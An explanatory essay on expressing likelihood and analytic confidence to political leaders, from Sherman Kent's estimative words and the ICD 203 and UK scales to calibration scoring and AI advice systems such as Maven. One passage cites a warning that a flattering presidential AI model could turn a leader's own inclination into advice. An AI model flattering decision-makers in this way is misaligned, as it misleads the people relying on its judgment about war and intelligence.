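# Communicating uncertainty and confidence in AI recommendations to political leaders

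## What "confidence" means when a machine advises a leader

People who advise political leaders on war and intelligence usually state how sure they are. Communicating uncertainty means expressing this in words or numbers that the leader will understand as the adviser meant them. Intelligence services have worked on this since the middle of the twentieth century, with human analysts in mind. Language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that answer questions in ordinary prose, now help people draft intelligence and propose military plans. Their answers can also include statements of confidence. Presidents and ministers rarely have the technical training to check these answers, so they have to rely mostly on the wording.

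The word "confidence" causes a good deal of the trouble. Suppose that armed men hold a group of hostages in a compound abroad, and an AI system sends a head of government this advice:

> We recommend the raid. It will likely succeed. Confidence: high.

The message is invented. "High" in its last line could describe at least five different things, and a leader who assumes the wrong one may approve a raid they would have refused if the same facts had been stated plainly.

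### Five readings of "high"

The plainest reading of "high" is that the raid has a high chance of success. This treats "high" as a likelihood, the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen. But the message already gives a likelihood with the word "likely", which covers 55 to 80 percent on the official American scale. A leader who reads "high" as a likelihood too has two estimates of the same event and may choose the more reassuring one. The leader could then mistake a raid with a 30 percent chance of failure for one that would hardly ever fail.

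The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets a rule against this mix-up for all American intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) forbid analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The hostage message would comply, since it states the two in separate sentences.

Intelligence analysts use "high confidence" to describe the basis for an estimate. ODNI asks them to give the likelihood of an event and, separately, their confidence in the basis for that judgment, which may rest on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their own grasp of the topic. Analysts usually call this analytic confidence and rate it high, moderate or low. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) show in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* how it can differ from likelihood. In their example, a forecaster who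 gives a candidate a 50 percent chance of winning may have studied the race rigorously and found it even, or may have studied nothing and have no reason to favor either side.

Two advisers might also give the raid a 70 percent chance of success for different reasons. One might have fresh drone footage and two informants inside the compound, while the other knows nothing about this rescue except that about 70 percent of earlier ones went well. A day of surveillance could change the second adviser's estimate a lot, which is a reason to wait if waiting is safe.

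Leaders act on analytic confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser retell the case of al-Kibar, a site in Syria where reports in 2007 indicated that a nuclear reactor was under construction. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, recalled telling President George W. Bush that the site was of course part of a weapons program. But analysts had found no reprocessing plant and no work on a warhead, so Hayden added, "I can only give this to you with low confidence." Bush replied that a preemptive strike needed an imminent threat, which was hard to argue on so weak a basis, and decided against one. A president who took "low confidence" to mean "probably not" would have made the same decision, but because of a misunderstanding.

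Language models bring in a meaning that human analysts seldom intend. When a user asks a model how sure it is, it can reply with a number, say 90 percent, for the probability that its own answer is correct. This is its stated confidence (technical papers call it verbalized confidence). For an exam question the idea is clear enough, because the answer is right or wrong. In the hostage message it is hard to tell what "the answer" would be:

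- If the answer is "the raid will succeed", then 90 percent is simply the likelihood again, and it contradicts "likely".
- If the answer is "the raid has a 55 to 80 percent chance", then 90 percent is a probability about a probability. One raid cannot prove it right or wrong, since a 70 percent chance is compatible with failure.
- If the answer is "you should order the raid", its correctness depends partly on what the leader values, and the outcome alone will not settle it.

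A leader might also take "confidence" to mean that the system has usually been right. Past accuracy is measured across many cases, so it doesn't change with the evidence in the current one. It also depends heavily on the kind of case. A system can have correctly labeled ten thousand vehicles in satellite images and still have no record of forecasting whether a rescue will succeed.

Because "Confidence: high" appears two short sentences after "We recommend", a leader could easily take it to mean that the system strongly recommends the raid.

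### Assessments and recommendations

An assessment is a judgment about what is true or what will happen, such as "the raid has a 70 percent chance of success". A recommendation is advice to take one course of action, and it depends on both assessments and a view of what is worth risking.

Count the rescue of all the hostages as 1 and the loss of all of them as 0. Let $p$ be the probability that the raid succeeds and $w$ the value, on the same scale, of waiting and negotiating. A failed raid may also do harm beyond the hostages' deaths, such as dead soldiers or a wider war; call that harm $c$. The raid is the better choice when

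$$p - (1-p)\,c > w, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{w + c}{1 + c}.$$

If the value of waiting ($w$) is 0.5, an adviser who counts only the hostages ($c = 0$) should recommend the raid at any chance of success above 50 percent. An adviser who thinks the further harm of a failure weighs as much as the hostages' lives ($c = 1$) should want more than 75 percent. If both put the chance at 70 percent, they will give opposite advice even though they agree on the facts. An adviser can also have good reason to strongly recommend a raid that will probably fail. If the captors are almost sure to kill everyone by morning, $w$ is close to 0, and the adviser who counts only the hostages should strongly recommend a raid with a 30 percent chance of success.

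American rules limit intelligence analysts to assessing, not recommending. ODNI forbids them to shape an assessment to advocate a policy, or to let a preference for a policy influence their judgments. They are still supposed to address "factors affecting opportunities for action", which gives the leader material for a decision, but someone else makes the recommendation and is accountable for it.

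A language model that produces the hostage message does both jobs in three sentences. Its recommendation implies some weighing of $w$ and $c$, even if nobody chose those weights, but the message states neither value. The strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith raises a similar concern in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026). Smith argues that earlier military technologies changed the means available to a strategist, while AI can also affect how people interpret their purposes and evaluate courses of action.

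### Where AI enters the chain of advice

Intelligence work is a form of delegation. Decision-makers cannot sit in on a foreign cabinet or watch a missile site themselves, so they hand over "their senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service (William Martin, the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst, in *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal). Collectors pass material to analysts, and analysts inform the commanders and advisers who advise the political leader. Analysts and commanders already use AI, but direct advice from a model to a political leader is so far a proposal.

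Among analysts, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and aerial imagery for the American government, was early to label machine-generated work. By June 2025 it was circulating products with a standard border reading "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. In Breaking Defense's *'No human hands': NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says*, the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, explained that the label distinguishes between machine interpretation of the image and machine dissemination of the product. He wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know this so they could ask further questions. The label is useful for showing who made the product, but readers still have to find out how likely the product is to be right.

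In a speech on April 9, 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) added that no human took part in the writing and that the report "may be the first" of its kind. Given the NGA's earlier products, it is safer to call the report a first for the CIA. Defense One did not say what the report was about or who read it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it played any part in a decision.

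Ellis also described plans for AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic software, which would help draft key judgments and compare drafts against tradecraft standards. Within a decade, officers would manage teams of AI agents. Ellis promised that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But key judgments are the lines of a report that senior readers are most likely to see, and they include the words for likelihood and confidence. A CIA journal article, *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. An analyst who accepts a fluent draft may also accept the likelihood and confidence levels it states.

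Commanders already have AI that proposes action. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, gathers drone video, satellite images, radar and other data on one map. Its algorithm also proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets for a given strike, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Maven's users include the Joint Staff, the officers who support the president's chief military adviser. The United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which began on February 28, 2026.

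It is less certain what language models contribute to Maven. A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson that they can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. CSIS points out that Palantir's 2023 video of an analyst asking an assistant for battle plans showed a notional scenario for future capabilities. The best evidence of real use comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Stanley told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven had generated courses of action for American strike units in the Iran war, down to attack routes and munitions. A ranked course of action is a recommendation, even if the system doesn't label it as one.

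NATO has its own version of the Maven Smart System. It reached "full technical operational capability" on June 22, 2026, and the alliance's security board cleared it for classified networks, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's August 12 notice, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) gives the same date, citing a military press release of June 30. About 550 people used the system in exercises at the Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine. The clearance also covers real missions, but NATO describes only exercises and tests in the notice.

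Maven also shows why a track record can be hard to rely on. When the model behind the system changes, the old model's record no longer applies, even though the screen may look the same to a commander. The NATO version supports any AI model, including those from Meta and the French company Mistral, with more to come. In the American version, Anthropic's Claude supplied the language abilities until a dispute over limits on its use led the Pentagon to order its removal, and CSIS found it unclear which company's model would replace it.

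Direct AI advice to a head of government is still only a proposal. Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, imagines President Kennedy consulting an AI system about courses of action during the Cuban missile crisis. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) proposes a single interface for the president, with specialized agents behind it that draw on classified and open data. DiNapoli thinks such a system is inevitable, but warns that a model that flatters could turn the president's own inclination into advice, which bears on the strength of its recommendations. The Trump administration's June 2026 directive keeps commanders, directors and agency heads accountable for meeting its obligations when they adopt AI, within a chain of command that runs through the elected president, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

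The meaning of "confidence" can change at each step from model to analyst to commander. An image-recognition model commonly gives each object a score, which is its estimate of how likely the label is to be correct. An analyst may report a high score as "high confidence", which colleagues will take as a judgment about the evidence. When a commander later says "we are confident in this option", the word refers to the plan.

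A fault in the evidence can go undetected through all of this. On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Central Command's preliminary assessment, intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long ago become a school. Klare says it is unclear whether AI played any part, and officials blamed human error. Either way, a model that relied on such a map could assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

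### Scoring an adviser's probabilities

Of the five readings, past accuracy can be measured most directly, if the adviser gives probabilities and someone records what happened. The same measures work for a person and a model.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true. A well-calibrated adviser's 80 percent estimates come true 80 percent of the time. To measure the mismatch, sort $N$ estimates into groups by stated probability. Group $k$ has $n_k$ estimates at probability $p_k$, of which a fraction $o_k$ came true. The calibration error is the average gap:

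$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\,|p_k - o_k|.$$

The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, works on single estimates. Write $y_i = 1$ if statement $i$ proved true and $y_i = 0$ if it proved false. The score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A perfect score is zero, and an adviser who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A false statement made with 95 percent confidence scores 0.9025, compared with 0.36 for one made with 60 percent confidence.

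Take an adviser with a record of 100 estimates:

| Stated probability | Estimates | Came true | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 |

The calibration error is (20 × 0 + 30 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.15) / 100 = 0.105. The squared distances add up to 4.8 for the 60 percent group, 6.6 for the 80 percent group and 9.125 for the 95 percent group, which gives a Brier score of about 0.205. Almost half of that total comes from the ten false statements that the adviser called 95 percent certain.

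*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of some 2,000 national security officials, describes overconfidence as consistently assigning too much certainty to one's judgments. Political psychologists often attribute it to such officials, while other scholars expect them to be underconfident because professional cultures discourage analytic risks. A leader deciding whether to order a raid needs to know which way an adviser errs, but the calibration error does not distinguish the two faults, since it ignores whether stated confidence is too high or too low. An overconfident adviser whose 80 percent estimates come true 70 percent of the time gets the same penalty as an underconfident one whose 80 percent estimates come true 90 percent of the time.

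A larger weakness of calibration is that an adviser can be perfectly calibrated without telling cases apart. In the table, 73 of the 100 statements proved true. An adviser who knew only that overall rate and answered "73 percent" every time would give the same answer for a well-scouted compound and for a trap, yet would have zero calibration error. The Brier score would be 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197, slightly better than that of the adviser who tried to distinguish the cases.

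What the lazy adviser lacks is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to statements that prove true than to those that prove false. One common measure takes every possible pair of one true and one false statement and asks how often the true one had the higher probability, counting a tie as half:

$$D = P(p_{\text{true}} > p_{\text{false}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{true}} = p_{\text{false}}).$$

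A value of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The adviser in the table has 73 × 27 = 1,971 such pairs. The true statement had the higher probability in 848 of them and tied in 685, so $D$ is about 0.60. The lazy adviser ties on every pair, so its $D$ is exactly 0.5.

The Brier score mixes the two qualities, and a standard decomposition separates them. With $\bar{o}$ for the overall share of true statements,

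$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - o_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}).$$

The first term penalizes poor calibration, the second rewards sorting cases into groups that turn out differently, and the third depends only on how mixed the outcomes were. For the adviser in the table, the sum is 0.0143 − 0.0061 + 0.1971. For the lazy adviser, the first two terms are zero. The better-informed adviser scores worse because the penalty for overstatement (0.0143) exceeds the reward for telling cases apart (0.0061).

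That penalty is fairly easy to remove. An aide who has the table can read the adviser's "95 percent" as 80 and "80 percent" as 70, and as long as new cases resemble the old ones, the Brier score falls to 0.191, below the lazy adviser's. If all 100 estimates had concerned raids, and the leader approved only those with a chance of success above 75 percent, the leader would approve 50 raids using the corrected figures, of which 40 would succeed, but none using the lazy adviser's. No such correction can help an adviser who gives every case the same number, because the record then provides no way to tell likelier successes from less likely ones.

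All these formulas need a probability and an outcome. "Confidence: high" gives no probability, and there is no outcome to check it against until someone specifies which statement it refers to.

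## Words for likelihood, from Sherman Kent to the official scales

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate on how likely the Soviet Union's satellite states were to invade Yugoslavia. Such estimates give senior policymakers the agencies' joint view. The key judgment was that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

Many people had approved that sentence. The CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote a draft from the agencies' contributions, about twenty specialists worked on it, and an interagency committee and the office's senior board, which included Sherman Kent, both reviewed it. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the authors had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman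 was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members the same question. One had meant 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between.

The board members had agreed on a phrase but meant different forecasts by it. Kent writes that this shook him perhaps more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether the board had spent five months only seeming to agree. Vague wording makes this easy, because a member who expects an invasion and one who doubts it can both sign the same sentence.

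### Kent's table

Kent worked on a remedy with Max Foster, a lawyer on the board. They began with the word "possible". Kent points out that any horse in a ten-horse race can possibly win, even one with three legs, but the odds against that one are overwhelming. He and Foster decided to keep "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate, and to forbid writers from modifying it. This ruled out "serious possibility", which suggested odds without stating them.

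For events whose odds analysts could estimate, the two men wanted a table. Their first version started from 11 expressions and attached odds to each, which made finer distinctions than the evidence could support. They started again from the numbers and settled on five grades between certainty and impossibility:

| Expression | Kent's percentage | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 100% | |
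| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |
| Impossibility | 0% | |

In a note for policymakers, Kent explained that if an estimate called it "unlikely" that Fidel Castro would try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, there was still about a 25 percent chance he would try. Even if the estimate said it was "almost certain" that he would not, there was up to a 5 percent chance he would. Kent observed in a footnote that a 30 percent chance of something important is highly significant, but a reader told that it is "improbable" will probably get a much more negative impression than the writer intended.

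The table had no expression for a chance of 15 percent, and Kent listed "unlikely" as a synonym of "probably not", which he centered on 30 percent rather than 25. Despite these flaws, anyone who used the table would have had to choose between "probable" and "probably not" for Yugoslavia, and the board's disagreement would have surfaced before the estimate was published.

### Poets and mathematicians

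A few offices pinned the table to their walls, and some enthusiasts wanted it printed inside the back cover of every estimate. Other colleagues ignored it or laughed. Kent, who counted himself among the "mathematicians", called its most determined opponents "poets", in mild disapproval.

The poets thought that a writer speculating about human affairs could convey only a general sense of things, and one of them accused Kent of giving language "a bogus precision". They wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible". Kent's example was a sentence saying that Khrushchev "may well" have had a certain idea. The word "well" raises the odds a little in the reader's mind, but by an amount the writer never has to defend. Kent called this fudging, and the poets invited him to write something without it.

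Kent admitted that the poets had one strong point, because many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer defines it. "I am not reconciled; I deplore it," he wrote.

The scheme would have been hard to enforce even without the poets, because writers needed synonyms and new ones kept appearing. Kent remembered that "we believe" came from General Smith, then the head of the CIA, who wrote it in a revision on a piece of yellow paper. Nobody was in a position to tell the director that the phrase was not allowed. Combining synonyms caused another problem. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 percent, then "we believe it is likely" would mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent. Writers almost never intended that, so Kent proposed that only "likely" should count.

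Other specialists already had their own definitions. Aerial photograph interpreters used "possible" for the explanation they thought most likely, which Kent would have called "probable". Their "probable" was close to his "almost certain". A policymaker who read both a photographic report and a national estimate could find the same word used with two meanings.

Foster soon left, and Kent dropped the idea of an agreed vocabulary. He spent the following years trying to convert colleagues one at a time. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey in the same issue of the CIA's journal, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

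### Percentages at the Defense Intelligence Agency

Kent's most willing followers were in the military. Daniel Graham, an Army general who had worked under him, later ran the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and had a version of Kent's table printed inside the cover of its estimates. Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* reproduces one from September 1975, which defined "probable" as 60 to 90 percent, a somewhat wider range than Kent's.

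Some readers at the Pentagon wanted numbers. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, complained repeatedly about phrases such as "it is believed" and "hostilities possibly will". General Samuel Wilson, who took over the DIA in 1976, shared Graham's frustration with the usual terms. He reasoned that if weather forecasters could give percentages, intelligence analysts could do better too.

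*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes a trial that the DIA began in January 1976. Analysts marked judgments in selected reports with a percentage for the probability that the judgment was valid and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. At the end of the trial the agency surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. A majority of respondents liked the percentages and said these increased their confidence in the agency's judgment, but few liked the letters. From July 1976 the DIA dropped the letters and put percentages on all major judgments in its Defense Intelligence Notices, a series of short reports.

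That support is weaker than it sounds, because only about one reader in six replied, and people who like a new format may be more likely to answer a survey about it. A CIA study from April 1977, based on interviews with 97 producers and consumers of intelligence, found little concern about words such as "probably", although the interviewees admitted that the words did not mean the same thing to everyone. None of them mentioned the numerical experiments as an example to follow.

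The percentages lasted at least until August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio found no document that settles why they ended, but he gives most weight to the departure of their sponsors, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Some analysts also feared that a percentage would make a hunch look more precise than it was. Don Mathis, who wrote such reports at the time, blamed poor training in some cases, and the agency's failure to keep consistent track of whether its judgments proved right. Without that record, the DIA could not check its calibration, so it lost much of the benefit of using numbers. But Vice Admiral W. D. Robertson, who oversaw the agency's production, thought that even simple numbers encouraged analysts to consider alternatives and compare their chances, a benefit that did not depend on scoring.

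Some national estimates still used numbers. A 1983 estimate on the Soviet space program used a five-step scale that ran from under 10 percent to over 90 percent. At least four estimates between 1992 and 1994, including ones on Croatia, Iraq and Russia, gave betting odds or percentages for key judgments. Most reports used only words, with no agreed table to explain them.

### The text box and the two official scales

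The next attempt came after a 2002 national estimate wrongly judged that Iraq was producing weapons of mass destruction. Mark Lowenthal, then a senior intelligence official, realized afterwards that policymakers might not know what analysts meant by "likely" or "high confidence", and he asked a colleague to write an explanation. In 2005 the National Intelligence Council began printing the explanation in its national estimates, in a text box titled "What We Mean When We Say".

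The box arranged the words along a line from "remote" to "almost certainly", with no percentages, so a reader could see that "very likely" was stronger than "likely" but not by how much. It used "might" as Kent had used "possible", for events whose likelihood analysts could not assess. "We cannot rule out" was for improbable events with consequences serious enough to mention. A separate part defined levels of analytic confidence. Lowenthal later called the page an intellectual success, and then asked, "do policymakers ever read this when they read an NIE?"

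Percentages became part of the rules for all American agencies in 2015, when ODNI added a table to its directive on analytic standards (ICD 203). The table gives analysts two sets of words to choose from. ODNI strongly encourages them not to mix the sets, and anyone who does must add a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing. According to Marchio, who led the rewrite of the directive in 2014, the table also gives analysts the option of using numbers.

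British intelligence has a comparable table, the Probability Yardstick. The current version appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The sign ≈ means "about".

| ICD 203 terms | ICD 203 range | Yardstick term | Yardstick range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | more than 0 to ≈5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | ≈10–20% |
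| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | ≈25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | ≈40% to less than 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | ≈55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | ≈80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | ≈95% to less than 100% |

The American ranges touch, so a chance of exactly 20 percent is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British ranges leave gaps at 5 to 10 percent, 20 to 25, 35 to 40, 50 to 55, 75 to 80, and 90 to 95, which together cover 30 of the 100 points on the scale. An analyst who thinks the chance is 78 percent has to move the estimate up or down to find a word for it, and a 50 percent chance has no word of its own. The gaps may prevent some arguments over borderline cases, since nobody has to decide which side of a line 77 percent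 falls on.

The two countries' reports can easily mislead a leader who works with both, because a 40 percent chance is "unlikely" in an American report and a "realistic possibility" in a British one. The British phrase also breaks Kent's first rule by modifying "possibility", and "realistic" sounds at least as encouraging as "serious" did in 1951.

"Likely" begins at about 55 percent on both the American and British scales, but it ends at 80 percent on the American scale and about 75 on the British. The difference could matter in the hostage example. Suppose the leader should approve the raid only if its chance of success is above 75 percent. An American "likely" could mean a chance above or below that threshold, while a British "likely" means the chance is probably too low. Ranges have also changed over time. The magazine Foreknowledge (2012) printed an earlier scale from the British defence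 ministry on which "likely" ran from 60 to 90 percent. An 85 percent chance was "likely" on that scale but is "highly likely" on the Yardstick.

Both governments have attached numbers to their words. The UK government says analysts should still write the words, because percentages could make judgments look overly precise when most do not rest on quantitative data. It used academic research to choose terms and ranges that match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. It also wants the Yardstick to stop analysts from writing sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which seem to contain a judgment without making clear what it is.

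In September 2025 ODNI was considering another revision of ICD 203, and how to express uncertainty was a major part of it. One idea was to show the degree of uncertainty with color and shading.

### The words analysts actually used

An official table helps only when analysts use the words in it. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, counted uses of 50 likelihood words in the key judgments of American estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. The sample was 120 estimates, 20 from each decade, according to *Saying One Thing And Doing Another* (2008) on the intelligence blog Sources and Methods. The most common word by far was "will", as in "X will happen". It occurred 717 times, about six times per estimate, and its frequency did not change significantly from decade to decade.

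No official scale includes "will" in this sense. The highest American range stops at 99 percent, and Michael Hayden, as director of the CIA, said that intelligence officers "cannot claim certainty for our judgments". Some analysts wrote this way because they felt they owed policymakers clear-cut judgments and a best guess, according to a reader of the blog who had 20 years' experience and had contributed to national estimates in the 1990s. But a leader cannot tell from "will" whether the best guess has a 60 percent or a 95 percent chance of being right.

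Kesselman also counted how often analysts had used the nine probability words that the National Intelligence Council had approved by then. They had relied almost entirely on "probably" and "likely" and used the others rarely or never. Because most of the estimates predate the list, the count shows how few distinctions analysts made when nobody required more, rather than whether they disobeyed the list.

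Even reports that print a scale have not always used it. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) examined the intelligence agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The assessment included a chart of fourteen probability terms, but its key judgments used none of them and gave levels of confidence instead.

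### What rounding costs

The poets, the DIA's doubters and the British government all worry that numbers make forecasts look more precise than they are. If they are right, rounding a forecast to a broad category should not make it less accurate, because the lost detail was noise. Rounding might even improve accuracy by making overconfident people's forecasts less extreme.

Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that took part in tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers gave percentages for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers calculated Brier scores for the original percentages, then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the range it fell into and scored it again. On the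 ICD 203 scale, for example, 90 percent is "very likely" and becomes 87.5. To avoid overstating the evidence, they treated the 380 questions, not the individual forecasts, as their observations.

They tried several sets of ranges, including the ICD 203 table. Another set had three equal ranges, for reports that use low, moderate and high confidence as if these were likelihoods. The coarsest had two, for reports that use only "we assess" or "we believe", from which a reader learns little more than that the statement is probably true.

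Some arithmetic shows what to expect. If an event has a true probability $q$ and the forecast is $r$, the Brier score will on average be

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)\,r^2 = q(1-q) + (r-q)^2.$$

The first term on the right, $q(1-q)$, is unavoidable. Rounding adds the second, which is the square of the difference between the rounded forecast and the true probability. For a forecaster who rightly says 90 percent, the unavoidable part is 0.09. Rounding to 87.5 raises the score by 0.7 percent, rounding to the middle of the top third (83.3) by 5 percent, and rounding to the middle of the top half (75) by 25 percent. For a forecaster who rightly says 99 percent, the same three kinds of rounding raise the score by about 4, 248 and 582 percent. Coarse words should therefore worsen scores most for forecasters who know when something is almost certain.

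The results followed this pattern. Each percentage in the table is the average increase in the Brier score, so higher is worse:

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | ICD 203 ranges | Three equal ranges | Two equal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
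| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The project called the top 2 percent of performers each year "superforecasters." Their percentage losses are so large partly because their scores were small to begin with, and a few questions pull the averages up. On the median question, using the ICD 203 ranges worsened their scores by 1.7 percent, while using the two-way split worsened them by 142 percent.

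These figures count against "we assess" but are fairly favorable to the official scale. For forecasters as a whole, the loss from using the ICD 203 ranges is less than one percent. The loss depends partly on the width of the ranges at the ends of the scale. When the researchers tried seven equal ranges, the top one ran from 86 to 100 percent, and the average loss for superforecasters rose from 6.1 to 40.4 percent. ICD 203 has a separate range above 95 percent, so it preserves more of the information in the best forecasters' estimates.

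Vagueness did help at the extremes of the scale, where rounding forecasts into seven equal ranges slightly improved the median score of forecasters as a whole. It also improved their average score under another rule that punishes confident mistakes more severely. This is what one would expect if ordinary forecasters say 0 or 100 percent too readily. Superforecasters did not need this correction, and rounding made their extreme estimates worse under both rules.

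Kent's division of analysts into two temperaments also looks less important in these data. Once the researchers controlled for overall accuracy, forecasters with higher numeracy scores or more education were no better at making fine distinctions. Practice, teamwork and about an hour's training in probability were all associated with finer distinctions, and an agency could provide all three without hiring different people.

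The study has limits as a guide to intelligence work. Its forecasts covered events 76 days ahead on average, so it doesn't show whether analysts could be as precise about events years away. All its questions concerned the future, while intelligence analysts also judge present facts, such as whether a building holds hostages. Nobody in the study wrote or read a probability word. The researchers replaced each word with the midpoint of its range, which assumes a reader who knows the official scale and applies it perfectly. Words will lose more information than the study measured whenever a reader has a different number in mind from the writer's. Kent's colleagues differed by up to 60 percentage points on the meaning of a phrase they had approved themselves.

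*Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, published in The Cipher Brief, argues for replacing the seven-point ICD 203 scale with four categories. Its author, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments, says that only "a tiny percentage" used the ICD 203 framework. Analysts mostly write "likely" and "unlikely". They also pass on much of their best work in emails and phone calls, where a seven-point scale is awkward. The author recalls debates over whether an event was "likely" or "very likely" that would have made no difference to the policymaker, and says the scale makes analysts "split hairs" over five percentage points.

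The report of neglect is one person's recollection, but it fits Kesselman's count. The complaint about splitting hairs is less convincing. Only the two end ranges of ICD 203 are as narrow as five points, while "likely" and "unlikely" each cover 25. Good forecasters also lose the most accuracy from rounding in those end ranges. Friedman and colleagues' results suggest that using four categories would lose more accuracy than using seven and less than using three, depending on where the boundaries lie. That loss might be acceptable if analysts actually used the four, since writing only "we assess" loses far more. But the difference between "likely" and "very likely" can decide a policy, as it would for the leader who needs a chance above 75 percent.

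## Analytic confidence, the second scale

A probability word, even one with an official range, doesn't show a leader how much the analysts know. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate described Iran as "unlikely" to enrich enough uranium for a bomb by 2013. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, point out that this could have meant a 10 percent chance or a 40 percent chance, and that either figure could have rested on reliable information or on speculation. An official scale makes the size of the chance clearer, since 10 percent is now "very unlikely" in American reports. Intelligence services rate analytic confidence to tell readers how sound the basis for an estimate is.

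The rating also addresses the concern that numbers look too precise, which former CIA analyst Kenneth Pollack raises in NPR's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). An analyst who shares this concern can give the number and add that the evidence is thin.

Likelihood and confidence can differ, but they are easy to mix up because they usually rise together. For example, an intercepted order to attack leads analysts to judge an attack more likely, and it also gives them better evidence for that judgment, which raises their confidence in it.

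Researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, traced the history of the confusion between confidence and likelihood in a paper that ODNI released in 2024. In the 1950s, "confidence" described the margins of error around figures such as Soviet production. In 1984, a committee on weapons and space systems drew up a "Confidence Level Table" that actually matched expressions of likelihood to ranges of probability.

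### High confidence in Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, American intelligence agencies completed an estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The declassified opening, *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), includes a box that sorts eight items into high, moderate and low confidence. The agencies did not explain what the levels meant.

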